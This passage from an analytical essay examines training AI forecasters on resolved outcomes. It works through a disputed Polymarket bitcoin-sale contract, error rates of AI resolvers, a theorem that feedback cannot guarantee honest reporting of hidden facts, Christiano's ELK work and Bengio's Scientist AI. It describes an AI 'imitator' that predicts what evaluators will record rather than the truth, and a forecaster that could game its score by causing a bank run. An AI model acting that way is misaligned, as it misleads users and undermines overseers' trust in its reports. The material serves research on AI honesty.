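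A contradiction proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but consistent forecasts can all be wrong too. The experts' forecasts of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction are consistent, and so are the superforecasters' 9% and 1%, so consistency checks cannot settle their disagreement. A model whose forecasts followed every official announcement could be perfectly consistent about every bridge in the country, even if the announcements were wrong. Answering 50% to every question and to its opposite also passes the simplest check. OpenForecaster8B's forecasts for events up to 2028 became more consistent overall, but nobody can yet tell whether they also became more accurate.

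### Whether skill over months carries over to decades

If none of these substitutes is good enough, a developer might train on questions that resolve soon and hope that the skill carries over to ones that take decades. The habits that help over a few months, such as starting from how often similar things have happened, should help somewhat over decades too. There is almost no direct evidence either way. The tournament's organisers plan to compare the same people's accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, and so far have only the earliest results.

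The near-zero correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100 shows that the best short-run forecasters do not share a view of the long run, so a developer could not settle the dispute about 2100 today by trusting them. It does not show whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, because nobody knows which beliefs about 2100 are accurate. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". They argue that better forecasting would save many lives even if it helped only with planning one to five years ahead.

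The evidence for AI systems covers even shorter periods. The models trained in the news experiments forecast events days to months away, and the Metaculus Cup lasted about four months. No published experiment appears to have tested whether training on the outcomes of these short-term questions improves forecasts over decades.

The hope that training on short-term questions will help with long-term ones is most reasonable when a long outcome consists of many short steps that have happened often before. If inspection records show that 1% of bearings fail each year, an answerer trained on one-year questions could learn that rate and calculate that about 61% will last fifty years. This assumes that old bearings fail no more often than new ones. If every bearing in the records is less than ten years old, the answerer could forecast each year's failures perfectly and still be badly wrong about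 the fiftieth year. For global catastrophes, there is no good annual rate to start from. With the two groups' estimates at 0.29% and 0.12% a year, it would take several thousand years of observation, on average, to produce twenty-to-one evidence for whichever group was right.

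## A disputed market on whether a company sold bitcoin

A question that resolves on time can still resolve wrongly. In the last week of May 2026, the American company Strategy sold 32 bitcoins. A Polymarket contract on whether the company would sell any by 31 May resolved "No" because Strategy didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. An answerer trained on that resolution would lose reward for correctly forecasting the sale.

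### The sale and the contract

Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, owns more than 800,000 bitcoins and had not reported selling any since December 2022. Polymarket offered a series of contracts on whether it would sell any by different deadlines. According to the resolution criteria reproduced by the market-data site Struct, a contract resolved yes if the company sold any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the date in the contract's title. The main sources were information from the company and the public record of bitcoin transactions, but a consensus of credible news reports also counted.

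Nobody seriously disputes that the sale took place in time. Strategy's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a disclosure to the American securities regulator, lists 32 bitcoins sold between 26 and 31 May at an average price of $77,135, for a total of about $2.5 million. The figures cover sales up to 4 p.m. Eastern time on 31 May, so the sale came about eight hours or more before the deadline.

The Block's *Michael Saylor's Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million* (2026) reported the sale at 8:09 the next morning. Polymarket had left the contract open for trading, and the price of a "Yes" share jumped from about 10 cents to about 80, according to Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset firm. At 1 p.m. Polymarket stated in a note added to the contract that no information from the company, transaction data or credible reporting had confirmed a sale within the time frame, and that later confirmation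 "does not qualify". Within seconds, "Yes" shares fell below one cent.

Traders twice disputed a proposed result of "No", which sent the question to a vote. Accounts differ on when "No" was first proposed. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) puts it before traders noticed the filing, and Galaxy puts it after Polymarket's note. The vote ended on 3 June. According to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), 98.6% of the voting power supported "No".

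Reports also differ on how much people wagered. Galaxy puts the trading volume at $301 million and Crypto Valley Journal (2026) at more than $60 million, and neither explains how it counted. Volume is a poor measure of the money at risk because it counts a share again each time someone resells it. Galaxy's share count is more useful. The ten largest holders on each side had about 120 million shares. Even if that figure combines both sides, one side held at least 60 million, and because each winning share pays $1, the contract paid out at least $60 million.

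Much of the betting seems to have come after the sale. Accrue's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by ___ ?*, an undated snapshot apparently taken before the filing, shows only $6.1 million traded on the May contract, with "Yes" at 8.4 cents. If that timing is right, bettors put most of the money on how the contract would resolve rather than on whether Strategy would sell.

### The date of the sale or the date of the news

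The traders who held "Yes" shares argued that the criteria depended on when Strategy sold, not on when it disclosed the sale. The company was the main source, and its filing dates the sale to May. A trader called willo2, who claimed to have lost $500,000, argued in The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) that if later confirmation could never count, Polymarket would have closed the contract on 31 May. Polymarket also tells users that a clarification cannot change a question's "fundamental intent".

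The other side replied that on the night of 31 May there was no public evidence of a sale, and so no basis for resolving the market "Yes". This argument has some practical force, because if any later disclosure can count, a "No" is never final. The company might reveal a May sale in a filing months afterwards. But the criteria did not exclude later disclosures until the afternoon of 1 June, when people had already bet on the old wording.

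Galaxy, which held "Yes" shares, called the note a retroactive rule change. Its claim that everyone who bought "Yes" predicted the future correctly goes too far. One trader bought some 700,000 shares at about 76 cents each after the news was out. By then he was predicting how the market would resolve rather than whether the company would sell, and his prediction was wrong.

Polymarket's contracts for 30 June and 31 December resolved "Yes" without a dispute, but that doesn't help either side because both the sale and the disclosure came before those deadlines. Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026) reports that two investors sued Polymarket in July over the May contract.

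### How token holders settle a dispute

Polymarket leaves most of its resolutions to UMA, a separate system run on a blockchain. Anyone can buy UMA's digital tokens, and the holders act as the resolver of last resort. Polymarket describes the process as follows:

1. Anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, usually $750.
2. For two hours, anyone else can dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the result stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
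3. After a dispute, someone makes a second proposal. If that also meets a dispute, the question goes to the token holders.
4. The holders debate the evidence on the chat platform Discord for a day or two and then vote.

To vote, a holder must stake tokens, or lock them up, and each vote counts in proportion to the stake. Voters have 24 hours to submit their votes in scrambled form and another 24 hours to reveal them, so nobody can see how others voted before submitting their own vote. A result needs votes backed by 65% of all staked tokens, or the question goes to another round.

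UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes the penalty for a "wrong" vote, meaning a vote against the winning result. When the system launched in 2023, voters lost 0.1% of their stake for each wrong or missed vote, and voters on the winning side shared the proceeds.

### Why the penalty pays voters to predict one another

Suppose a voter with $10,000 in tokens is certain that Strategy's filing makes "Yes" the right answer, but thinks "No" has a 95% chance of winning. She loses $10 if she votes for the losing side, so her expected penalty is $9.50 for voting "Yes" and 50 cents for voting "No", regardless of what she believes about the sale.

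Her position is much like that of forecasters under reciprocal scoring. UMA's *The Power of Blind Consensus* (2025) defends the votes with much the same argument, that people who can't see one another's choices will converge on the truth. That is probably right for the score of a football match, because no other answer is as obvious as the true score.

It works less well when a different answer is just as obvious. Every voter learned from Polymarket's note which result the platform wanted, and knew that the others had read it too. Galaxy found that UMA's voters treat such notes as binding and have never overturned one. Hiding the votes does not make the voters independent when they have all read the same note and spent a day or two discussing it on the same Discord channels. The trader willo2 argued that voters had to ratify the result however ridiculous they found it, because the new rule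 was now part of the contract. On that view, the 98.6% shows how token holders treat Polymarket's notes, but is very little evidence of whether they thought the sale had happened in May.

The penalty is also too small to deter a voter who has bet on the result. One trader in the Strategy contract held 49,695 "Yes" shares, which would have paid nearly $50,000 if "Yes" had won. There is no sign that he voted. But a voter with that bet and $10,000 in tokens would gain on average by voting "Yes" if her vote had more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of changing the result. Small token holders rarely have even that chance, though large ones may.

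### Who votes, and how often it matters

In May 2026, The Wall Street Journal examined a year of votes by matching blockchain records to Polymarket accounts. It linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to a Polymarket account. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had money on the result. The true share may be higher, since the newspaper could count only linked accounts. In most disputes, more than half of the votes came from the ten largest wallets.

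Polymarket's spokeswoman answered that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote. If a fifth of those have a voter with a financial interest in the outcome, that is about one contract in 2,500. A financial interest doesn't prove that a decision was bad, and a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA told the newspaper that the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. One voter, who goes by "Scout", admitted betting on disputes he was voting on. He defended the practice by saying that voters with no money at stake spend at most five minutes on the research.

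The 0.2% figure counts only results that were disputed all the way to a vote, so a developer who wants training data can't treat it as the error rate. UMA advertises that 98.2% of its results went undisputed, but an undisputed result can be wrong if nobody was paying attention during the two hours. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, written to explain how a market on a baseball game resolved wrongly, points out that the system assumes someone is available to dispute an incorrect proposal. That person must also care enough to risk a $750 bond.

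### What an answerer would learn from the record

An answerer trained on resolutions learns to forecast what the resolver will record. Suppose an event has probability q. If it happens, the resolver misses it with probability a, and if it doesn't happen, the resolver wrongly records it with probability b. The record can then show a yes in two ways. Either the event happens and the resolver catches it, which has probability q(1 − a), or it doesn't happen and the resolver records it anyway, which has probability (1 − q)b. Under a proper scoring rule, the report with the best expected score is the sum:

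q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

A forecaster might be certain on 30 May that Strategy has sold, but give it only a 40% chance of disclosing the sale by the deadline. If the resolver counts only sales disclosed in time, then q is 1, a is 0.6 and b is 0, so she should report 40%. Her expected Brier score is then 0.24, compared with 0.60 if she reports her actual belief of 100%.

This can be used to test the claim in *Future-as-Label* that a resolver's errors are harmless noise as long as the resolver never sees the forecasts. Hiding the forecasts prevents the answerer from persuading the resolver to make a mistake, but the answerer can still learn to reproduce errors it can predict.

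Five invented cases show the difference:

| Case | q | a | b | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare event, random errors | 1% | 5% | 5% | 5.9% |
| Near-certain event, random errors | 99% | 5% | 5% | 94.1% |
| Certain sale, usually disclosed too late | 100% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Possible sale, always disclosed at once | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Unlikely budget cut, source that exaggerates | 10% | 0% | 50% | 55% |

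In the first two rows, the resolver has the same error rate e on every question, whether the true answer is yes or no. The best report becomes e + (1 − 2e)q, which pulls every forecast towards 50% but keeps them in the right order. A developer who has measured e can recover q by subtracting e from the forecast and dividing by 1 − 2e. The claim therefore nearly holds for random errors. It fails mainly for rare events like the one in the first row, where the answerer reports almost six times the true probability.

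The other errors are worse because they vary with the question. The answerer gives the certain sale in the third row a lower forecast than the possible sale in the fourth, so someone using it to judge which company was more likely to sell would pick the wrong one. No single correction can fix this, because a developer would have to know a and b for each kind of question.

Unlike luck, such errors also don't average out with more data. The deadline in the Strategy contract fell on a Sunday, and the company filed on the Monday. If the same thing happened with many contracts, an answerer could learn that companies rarely file at weekends and lower its forecasts for any sale close to a Sunday deadline. Each further example would reinforce this pattern, and following it would improve the answerer's score.

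The best-scoring answer was furthest from the truth after Strategy's filing. By the afternoon of 1 June the sale was public, but an AI that had read both the disclosure and Polymarket's note would have scored best by giving "Yes" a probability below 1%, as the traders did. A human rater who had read the disclosure and took the question at face value would have marked that answer down. On this question, the rating would have been a better guide to what Strategy did than the market's recorded outcome.

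Researchers who build their own records face a similar problem. To avoid the delays in UMA's process, *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that meets the contract's criteria rather than by the time of resolution. This is sensible for most news, which is reported within hours, but for Strategy's sale it gives 1 June at the earliest.

### When a word is in dispute

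The formula assumes that there is a fact for the resolver to get right or wrong. In June 2026, traders had put $345 million into a Polymarket contract on peace between the United States and Iran when the two governments announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reported on 15 June that UMA's token holders would decide whether the agreement qualified, and that nine of them controlled half the voting power.

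Waiting for a late filing would have settled when Strategy sold, but no such document could settle what "permanent" means. An interim agreement might count as permanent because it ended the fighting with no date for resuming it, or might not count because both sides still had to negotiate a final one. Until someone decides how to read the word, there is no q for the resolver to measure, even with error, and an answerer trained on the result has to forecast how the token holders will read it as well as how the diplomacy will turn out.

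Such disputes are common. Protos describes a contract on whether Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit, which resolved "No" although several news outlets had called his outfit a suit. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that traders argued over whether Polymarket's own American platform was "live" when only a small group of testers could use it. Sometimes the form of the contract leaves no right answer. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, where the organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market could record only one.

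The reward therefore still depends on someone's judgment, but a resolver's judgment does less harm than a rater's. A resolver decides each question once, usually without reading the answerer's argument, so a wrong answer earns no extra reward for being persuasive. It can still be rewarded for matching how the resolver tends to decide.

### How often AI resolvers are wrong

Outcome training needs thousands of resolutions, far more than people can check, so developers mostly use language models as resolvers. The clearest measurement of their errors comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). The researchers had a group of AI agents resolve 1,499 generated questions and then hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of them again, chosen at random. Four of the AI resolutions were wrong. The study gives the error rate as 4.9%, with a 95% interval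 from 1.6% to 9.8%. (The 4.9% matches 5/102, the result of a common correction for small samples that adds one right and one wrong case.)

The average may conceal a bias in how the AI system handles faulty questions. The expert judged that three of the 100 questions were faulty and should have been annulled, meaning left without an answer, but the system annulled only one of them. It annulled 0.3% of the whole set, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. The researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions should have been annulled, and see the lower rate as a sign of well-written questions. By that estimate, the system answered yes or no to most of the questions it should have annulled. If it usually answers "no" in such cases, for example because it finds no clear evidence of the event, an answerer can learn to say no to badly worded questions.

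Error rates also depend heavily on the subject. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that the older model GPT-4o answered 89.3% of Polymarket questions correctly, while a system tested by the company Chainlink Labs reached 99.7% on sport. Models did worse on questions about the order of events, such as whether one announcement came before another, and the dispute over Strategy was about a question of this kind. The survey compares these figures with an accuracy of 98.2% for the answers that people give to UMA. That number is identical to UMA's own share of undisputed results, so it probably counts every unchallenged answer as correct.

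Even an AI resolver that read every document correctly would have to choose which rule to apply. It should record "Yes" if it has Strategy's filing and the original criteria, but "No" if it also has Polymarket's note. A developer who combined questions from news articles with questions from Polymarket could therefore get both answers for the same event, and a model trained on them might learn to give different answers about the same sale depending on whether the question was worded like a contract.

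*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes that language models resolve the ordinary cases and pass the ambiguous ones to people. That should cut the cost without much loss of accuracy, provided the models can identify the ambiguous cases. The agents based on Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. All five annulments came from another model, Opus 4.5, which handled the disputed cases.

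### Tighter criteria and what they cost

The dispute could be blamed on a carelessly written contract. Galaxy recommends fixing the criteria when a market opens, stating whether the date of the event or of its confirmation counts, and barring anyone with a bet from voting on the result. It also recommends having no vote where a filing or a price feed can settle the question. Polymarket already settles short-term bets on prices this way. A formula compares the average price at the start and the end of a period, so the same data always give the same result.

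These are good proposals, and a developer who writes her own questions can adopt them immediately. She could also correct the Strategy contract's label by hand instead of using the payout, or drop every disputed question, which would remove very little data. Dropping them would give the answerer no practice on questions where the event and the record differ, but that is better than teaching it wrong answers.

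More precise criteria can make a forecast easier to misread, though. If the contract had asked whether Strategy would announce a sale by 31 May, anyone could have resolved it the next morning. But someone certain of the sale could honestly have forecast 40%, because the company might not have announced it by then. That 40% would mislead a shareholder who wants to know whether the company is selling its bitcoins, unless she reads the criteria closely and works out how likely a late disclosure is.

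Naming a single source has a similar effect. Protos describes a contract on whether the US government's cost-cutting department would cancel $3 billion of diversity contracts, with a particular tracking website as the source. The website showed more than $3 billion, but its total rested on false claims by the department itself. The criteria were perfectly clear. They just weren't about the cuts any more, and an answerer trained on many questions like this one would learn to forecast the department's claims. (People can also falsify a source in order to win a bet, which is a separate problem.)

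A better question would be "Did Strategy sell any bitcoin by 31 May, according to any filing it makes by 31 August?" This keeps the date of the sale but allows three more months for evidence to appear. If the chance of disclosure in that time is 99%, the best probability to report when a sale is certain to have happened rises from 40% to 99%, which nearly answers the shareholder's question. The developer would have to wait three months for each label or use only events at least three months old. The extra time helps only with sales that the company eventually reports. If it never reports a sale and nobody traces the transaction, the resolver will still record "No" in August.

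## A weather reporter asked about what nobody measures

People can ask an AI about facts that are never recorded, and waiting longer to score its answers doesn't help with those. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied cases where developers can check only some of the questions they care about. In their main example, developers score an AI's answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, which a weather station measures, and then ask it whether the sun was shining, which the station doesn't measure. They prove that even perfect feedback during training cannot guarantee an honest answer about the sunshine.

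### What the developers can score

The researchers draw the example as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to the things they affect. Arrows run from sunshine to the three measurements, because sunny days differ from dull ones in temperature, rain and wind. Arrows also run from the measurements and the question to the AI's answer, because the AI reads both. The answer and the measurements determine the score, which is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs directly from sunshine to the score, because the developers can't base the score on something they didn't observe.

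Sunshine is therefore a latent variable. Neither the developers nor the AI observe it, but the AI may be better at inferring it. A cold, dry, windless winter day is often sunny, because the clear skies that let the sun through also let heat escape at night. A developer who doesn't know this might look at the same temperature, rainfall and wind readings and guess that the day was dull.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it gives the value the AI considers most likely, and truthful if it is correct. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. The definition covers single best guesses, such as "the sun was shining", but not probabilities.

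An AI is robustly capable if it finds the best-scoring way to answer however conditions change. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the developers score answers about wind against another station's readings. Once a robustly capable AI learns of the fault, it stops copying the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements. No real system is this good, but assuming one is rules out incompetence as an explanation for misleading answers. If even a robustly capable AI might mislead people about the sunshine, making AI more capable will not solve the problem.

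### Why perfect feedback is not enough

The evaluator is whatever decides which answers were right, which need not be a person. If it makes predictable mistakes during training, it rewards the AI for repeating them. For example, if the thermometer stands beside a warm wall and always reads two degrees too high, an AI scores best by adding two degrees to its own estimate. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable AI will then answer as the evaluator does, even where it believes something else. Their proof covers only the training conditions, so the AI might add two degrees at this station and answer honestly everywhere else. Occasional random mistakes do less harm, because the value the AI thinks most likely is still the one most likely to be marked right.

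The main theorem assumes an evaluator that makes no mistakes at all during training. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. An AI could have the goal of saying what is true, or the goal of saying what the evaluator will accept.
2. The evaluator is always right during training, so the same answers get full marks under both goals.
3. Somewhere outside training, the evaluator would be wrong. On the cold winter day, it would accept "dull" when the sun was shining, so the two goals require different answers.
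4. An AI that aims only to match the evaluator still gets a perfect score throughout training. A training method that might produce any AI with a perfect score might therefore produce this one.

Friedl and colleagues call such an AI an evaluation simulator, or more plainly an imitator. Studying its training answers more closely would not expose it, because an honest reporter would give the same answers.

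A proper scoring rule doesn't change this. It gives a forecaster a reason to be honest about a question that somebody will score. Friedl and colleagues compare this with an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. The auctioneer needs honesty only in that auction, where the bidder stands to win or lose, but developers need an AI that stays honest even when nobody will ever score the answer.

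### What "not certain" leaves open

The researchers state in their abstract that no feedback-based training that depends only on an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI. But their theorem covers only training that is indifferent between all robustly capable AIs, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

The proof shows that an imitator with a perfect score can exist, but not how likely training is to find it. Even when the reward depends only on behaviour, the structure of a neural network and the way it learns make some solutions much easier to reach than others. If honest reporting were easier to reach than imitation, training might produce an honest answerer 999 times in 1,000. The theorem would still be true in that case, as it would if training produced the imitator that often.

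The researchers also assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so that both mean the same thing by "sunshine". Dropping this assumption would probably make the problem worse. An AI with very different concepts might have no belief that corresponds to the question, which would make it unclear what an honest answer is. Every question must also ask for the value of one variable, which excludes questions about why it rained.

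The theorem doesn't cover training that uses information from inside the network. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing some of the feedback on interpretability methods, which are meant to identify a model's beliefs from its internal workings. But they acknowledge that developers usually can't access those beliefs precisely.

### An inspection that nobody witnessed

In outcome training, the resolver replaces the evaluator. Suppose a county engineer signs a report two years after the bridge reopens, stating that she examined the bearings on 3 May. In fact, she stayed at her desk and copied the previous year's report. Nobody saw her, she will never tell anyone, and the bearings are sound, so no accident will lead to an inquiry. Someone asks an answerer whether she examined the bearings that day.

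The answerer has both reports, which are worded identically, and a log showing that the engineer's car was in the office car park all day. Suppose nine in ten engineers make the visit, and that the identical wording and the parked car are each, independently of the other, nine times as likely if she stayed away as if she went. The wording lowers the probability of a visit from 90% to 50%, and the car lowers it to 10%, which is the answer an honest reporter gives.

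The imitator estimates what a resolver would record. If she went, the resolver records a yes. If she didn't, there is perhaps a 5% chance that somebody finds out in time, so the resolver still records a yes with 95% probability. The imitator answers 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95, or about 96%.

| Question | Honest reporter | Imitator | Likely record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the bridge reopen by 1 June? | 20% | 20% | Correct |
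| Will it rain at the weather station tomorrow? | 60% | 60% | Correct |
| Did the engineer examine the bearings on 3 May? | 10% | 96% | Wrong |

The calculation is the same as for a market that misses late disclosures, but the answerer is wrong for a different reason. In the Strategy dispute, training on the contract would have taught the answerer an incorrect label. Here, every label it received may have been correct, but it never trained on the engineer's report.

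Choosing training questions with more reliable records does not get rid of the imitator. It scores better than the honest reporter when the records contain predictable errors, because it predicts the errors too, and the two tie when the records are perfect. Over many resolved questions, honest reporting can never earn a higher average score than accurately predicting the record, so any advantage for honesty has to come from something other than the reward.

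### From imitating people to imitating records

In 2021, before the theorem appeared, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the problem in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He imagined an AI that learns both to make money and to answer questions, but is trained to answer using only questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a company's shares because it has inferred that the executives are holding merger talks, its owner would want to know about the talks. Training might produce what Christiano called the intended policy, which reports everything relevant that the AI knows, or the instrumental policy, which gives whatever answer scores well.

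Christiano gave two reasons why training might favour the instrumental policy. People's answers contain predictable errors, which this policy can reproduce. And an AI that already predicts people's behaviour can reuse that ability to predict their answers, while honest reporting may require a new way of putting its thoughts into words. He added that an AI could learn to game the score "regardless of what loss function we choose", so switching from ratings to outcomes would not rule this out. In his experience, many machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected to find a way to make sufficiently capable models generalise honestly, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical.

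Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, started from an imaginary AI that learns from outcomes. It guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each action it could take, and the later footage shows whether a prediction was right. But if a thief tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond, the AI can predict the footage perfectly even though the diamond is gone.

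The developers therefore train another part of the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using scenes simple enough for people to judge. This part could learn to translate the AI's own picture of the room into words, or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the footage. Both methods give the same answers to every training question, and Christiano and his co-authors could not say which one training would produce. Installing more cameras would make tampering harder, but they did not want to rely on that, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool all of them.

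Replacing a human judge with later events can thus still produce an imitator, but it would imitate the record instead of the rater, which is a considerable improvement. An imitator of the rater who believed the county's announcement would put the bridge's chance of opening at 95%, while an imitator of the June record would put it at 20%. The second imitator would also give the right answer about the television that turned out not to have 8K, and about anything else that comes out before the deadline. It misleads people only about facts that stay hidden or are recorded wrongly. But events can affect the reward only through the traces they leave, and where they leave none, waiting won't help a user check the answer.

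### Whether honesty is simpler

Even if the reward can't distinguish honest reporting from imitation, the way the network learns might favor one over the other. A common hope is that training finds the simplest model that fits the data, and that honest reporting is simpler than imitation. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, examined this hope in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He compared two models that share the same picture of the world and the same reasoning, and differ only in the last step. The honest model translates its own conclusion about the question into English. The mimic searches its conclusions for what a human would say in reply, and outputs that.

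The mimic's last step, taken alone, seems shorter to describe than the honest model's. The mimic can treat the question as a string of characters and look up the human's reaction, whereas the honest model needs something like a dictionary between its internal concepts and English. Length matters because simplicity is usually formalised so that each extra bit of description halves a model's initial probability. Ten extra bits would make the honest model about a thousand times less likely at the start.

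However, a model of the world that includes people already contains a lot of information about English, which the honest model could reuse. Hubinger thought this would "very plausibly" cancel the mimic's advantage, but gave two cases in which it would not. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, there is no easy way to extract their language. If it represents human reasoning along with its biases, the honest model might copy the biases too and end up answering just like the mimic. Even if the mimic's advantage were cancelled, neither model would be favoured over the other, so something else would still have to favour the honest one.

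Christiano had proposed a fix in which the model leaves a gap where its picture of the human should be, then fills the gap so that the honest answer and the human's answer agree. The information needed for honest translation would then also help to specify the human, so it would not add to the total information the model needs. Hubinger found several ways around this. In a later version of the proposal, the two answers had to agree only on questions that the human could understand. The model could then fill the gap with a human who understands nothing, and the requirement would never apply. He judged this "basically fatal" to that version. The exchange is theoretical and includes no experiments.

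The comparison might turn out differently for outcome training. To imitate a resolver, the answerer has to know which sources the resolver uses, how it handles late disclosures and which secrets tend to come out. An honest reporter can answer the bridge question without knowing any of this, which might make honesty the simpler solution. But most answerers start as language models, which have already learned to predict what newspapers and officials write, so they may need to learn little more to imitate a resolver.

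No published experiment appears to have measured which of these effects is stronger. Some outcome-trained models are better calibrated on science and trivia questions, but that isn't evidence either way, because an honest reporter and an imitator would do equally well on questions with recorded answers.

### Testing with secrets that later came out

Some hidden facts eventually become observable. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified the planet through a telescope. In September 1846, Johann Galle found it about one degree from the position they had calculated. Friedl and colleagues use this as an example of a latent variable that became observable, and note that developers can sometimes use such discoveries to give better feedback.

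Developers could instead train the answerer on ordinary public outcomes and test it on facts that were secret at the information cutoff but came out later, without ever training on those facts. An honest reporter should do well on this test even where the public record at the time was wrong.

A secret that is about to be announced, such as a merger between two companies, would make a poor test because the imitator expects the announcement and gives the same answer as the honest reporter. The most useful secrets are those that came out by luck. Suppose a colleague's photograph turns up ten years later and shows the engineer at her desk all through 3 May. The honest reporter's 10% then gets a Brier score of 0.01, and the imitator's 96% gets about 0.92.

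A test made up only of exposed lies would have a different fault, because an answerer that distrusted every official report would pass it. Whole archives that a government opens on a fixed schedule would be better, because they confirm some official accounts and contradict others. The developers would also need to keep everything in the archives out of the answerer's training text.

Passing such a test would be evidence of honesty about hidden facts, but weaker evidence about facts that never come out, which people may have concealed more carefully. The test would also lose its value if developers kept retraining the model until it passed, because the archives would effectively become part of the training. A model that had learned to predict what archives reveal could then pass as easily as an honest one. Friedl and colleagues call for experiments on whether honesty carries over from easy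 questions to hard ones, but report none.

### Treating records as claims to be explained

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a design called Scientist AI, which gives recorded statements a different role in training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work:

1. A program rewrites the training data. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a claim, with its source and date. The entry for the inspection would be "The engineer signed a report stating that she examined the bearings", which is true whether or not she did.
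2. A component called the Explainer suggests unobserved statements that could account for the data. Whenever somebody claims something, one of these statements must be that the claim is true.
3. A component called the Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training pushes these probabilities towards the ones that best account for all the data together. "She examined the bearings" accounts for her signature, but poorly for the copied wording and the parked car.
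4. A user asks for the probability of the statement itself, "She examined the bearings", instead of asking what somebody would say about it.

Under this scheme, the resolver's records would also mostly be claims. The training data would include the claims that UMA's token holders voted "No" on the Strategy contract and that the company's filing reported a sale in May, and the Predictor would have to find the most likely explanation for both. Its target is the probability that the evidence supports, given reasonable starting assumptions, so it can be honest and still wrong when the evidence is thin.

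Friedl and colleagues say their results apply equally to systems that are not agents, such as Scientist AI. They give no separate proof, but having no goals in the world would indeed not exempt a system by itself, because the theorem depends only on which answers earn the best score. A better defence is that the design tests answers about hidden facts indirectly, by how well they fit with the rest of the data, rather than by comparing them with an evaluator's answers. If the data fit only when "She examined the bearings" has its ordinary meaning, then training doesn't reward the honest reporter and the imitator equally, and the theorem doesn't apply.

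That condition may not hold. The Predictor might come to use the same words to mean "Officials accept that she examined the bearings". If that meaning accounted for the data just as well, training could again produce the imitator. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to settle on the ordinary meaning because a single fact can explain many people's statements, while a description of what each person would say has to account for them separately. They also expect the distinction between facts and claims to carry over from well-measured subjects to those with few direct measurements, because the same language describes both. They present these expectations as premises that still need testing.

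They also concede that they have not fully solved the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. The network could hold beliefs that it cannot put into words, and those beliefs could steer its answers even while its explanations were coherent. They argue that steering towards serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which training would be unlikely to produce. But that argument concerns dangerous behaviour, and it gives little reason to rule out a single wrong answer about one engineer's visit.

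The case for Scientist AI is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list what the program that rewrites the data must achieve but do not provide a finished one, and their accuracy results describe what happens as data and computing power grow without limit. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million, while training a model as large as those of the leading companies would cost billions. He also reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as on paper, or ready soon enough to matter.

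A smaller experiment could use Bengio and colleagues' suggestion of fine-tuning an existing language model with their objective on rewritten data, although their full design would not start from such a model. Researchers could then compare the result with an outcome-trained version of the same model on questions about secrets that later came out. Ordinary resolved questions would not show which of the two was only predicting the record.

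## A newspaper forecast that can cause a bank run

A published forecast can change the event it predicts, so an AI trained to forecast well may be able to improve its score by changing the event. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. The AI could accurately forecast a 10% chance of a run, and the bank would probably survive. But it would get a better score by forecasting that a run is certain, because that forecast would raise the chance of a run to about 95%.

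When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, researchers call this performative prediction. Hudson (2024) gives examples in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Forecasts of inflation change what people buy, forecasts of crime change where the police go, and forecasts of mortality change how people use healthcare. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. For example, a warning that bearings will arrive late can lead the county engineer to find others in time.

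### How readers react

If the newspaper prints the probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

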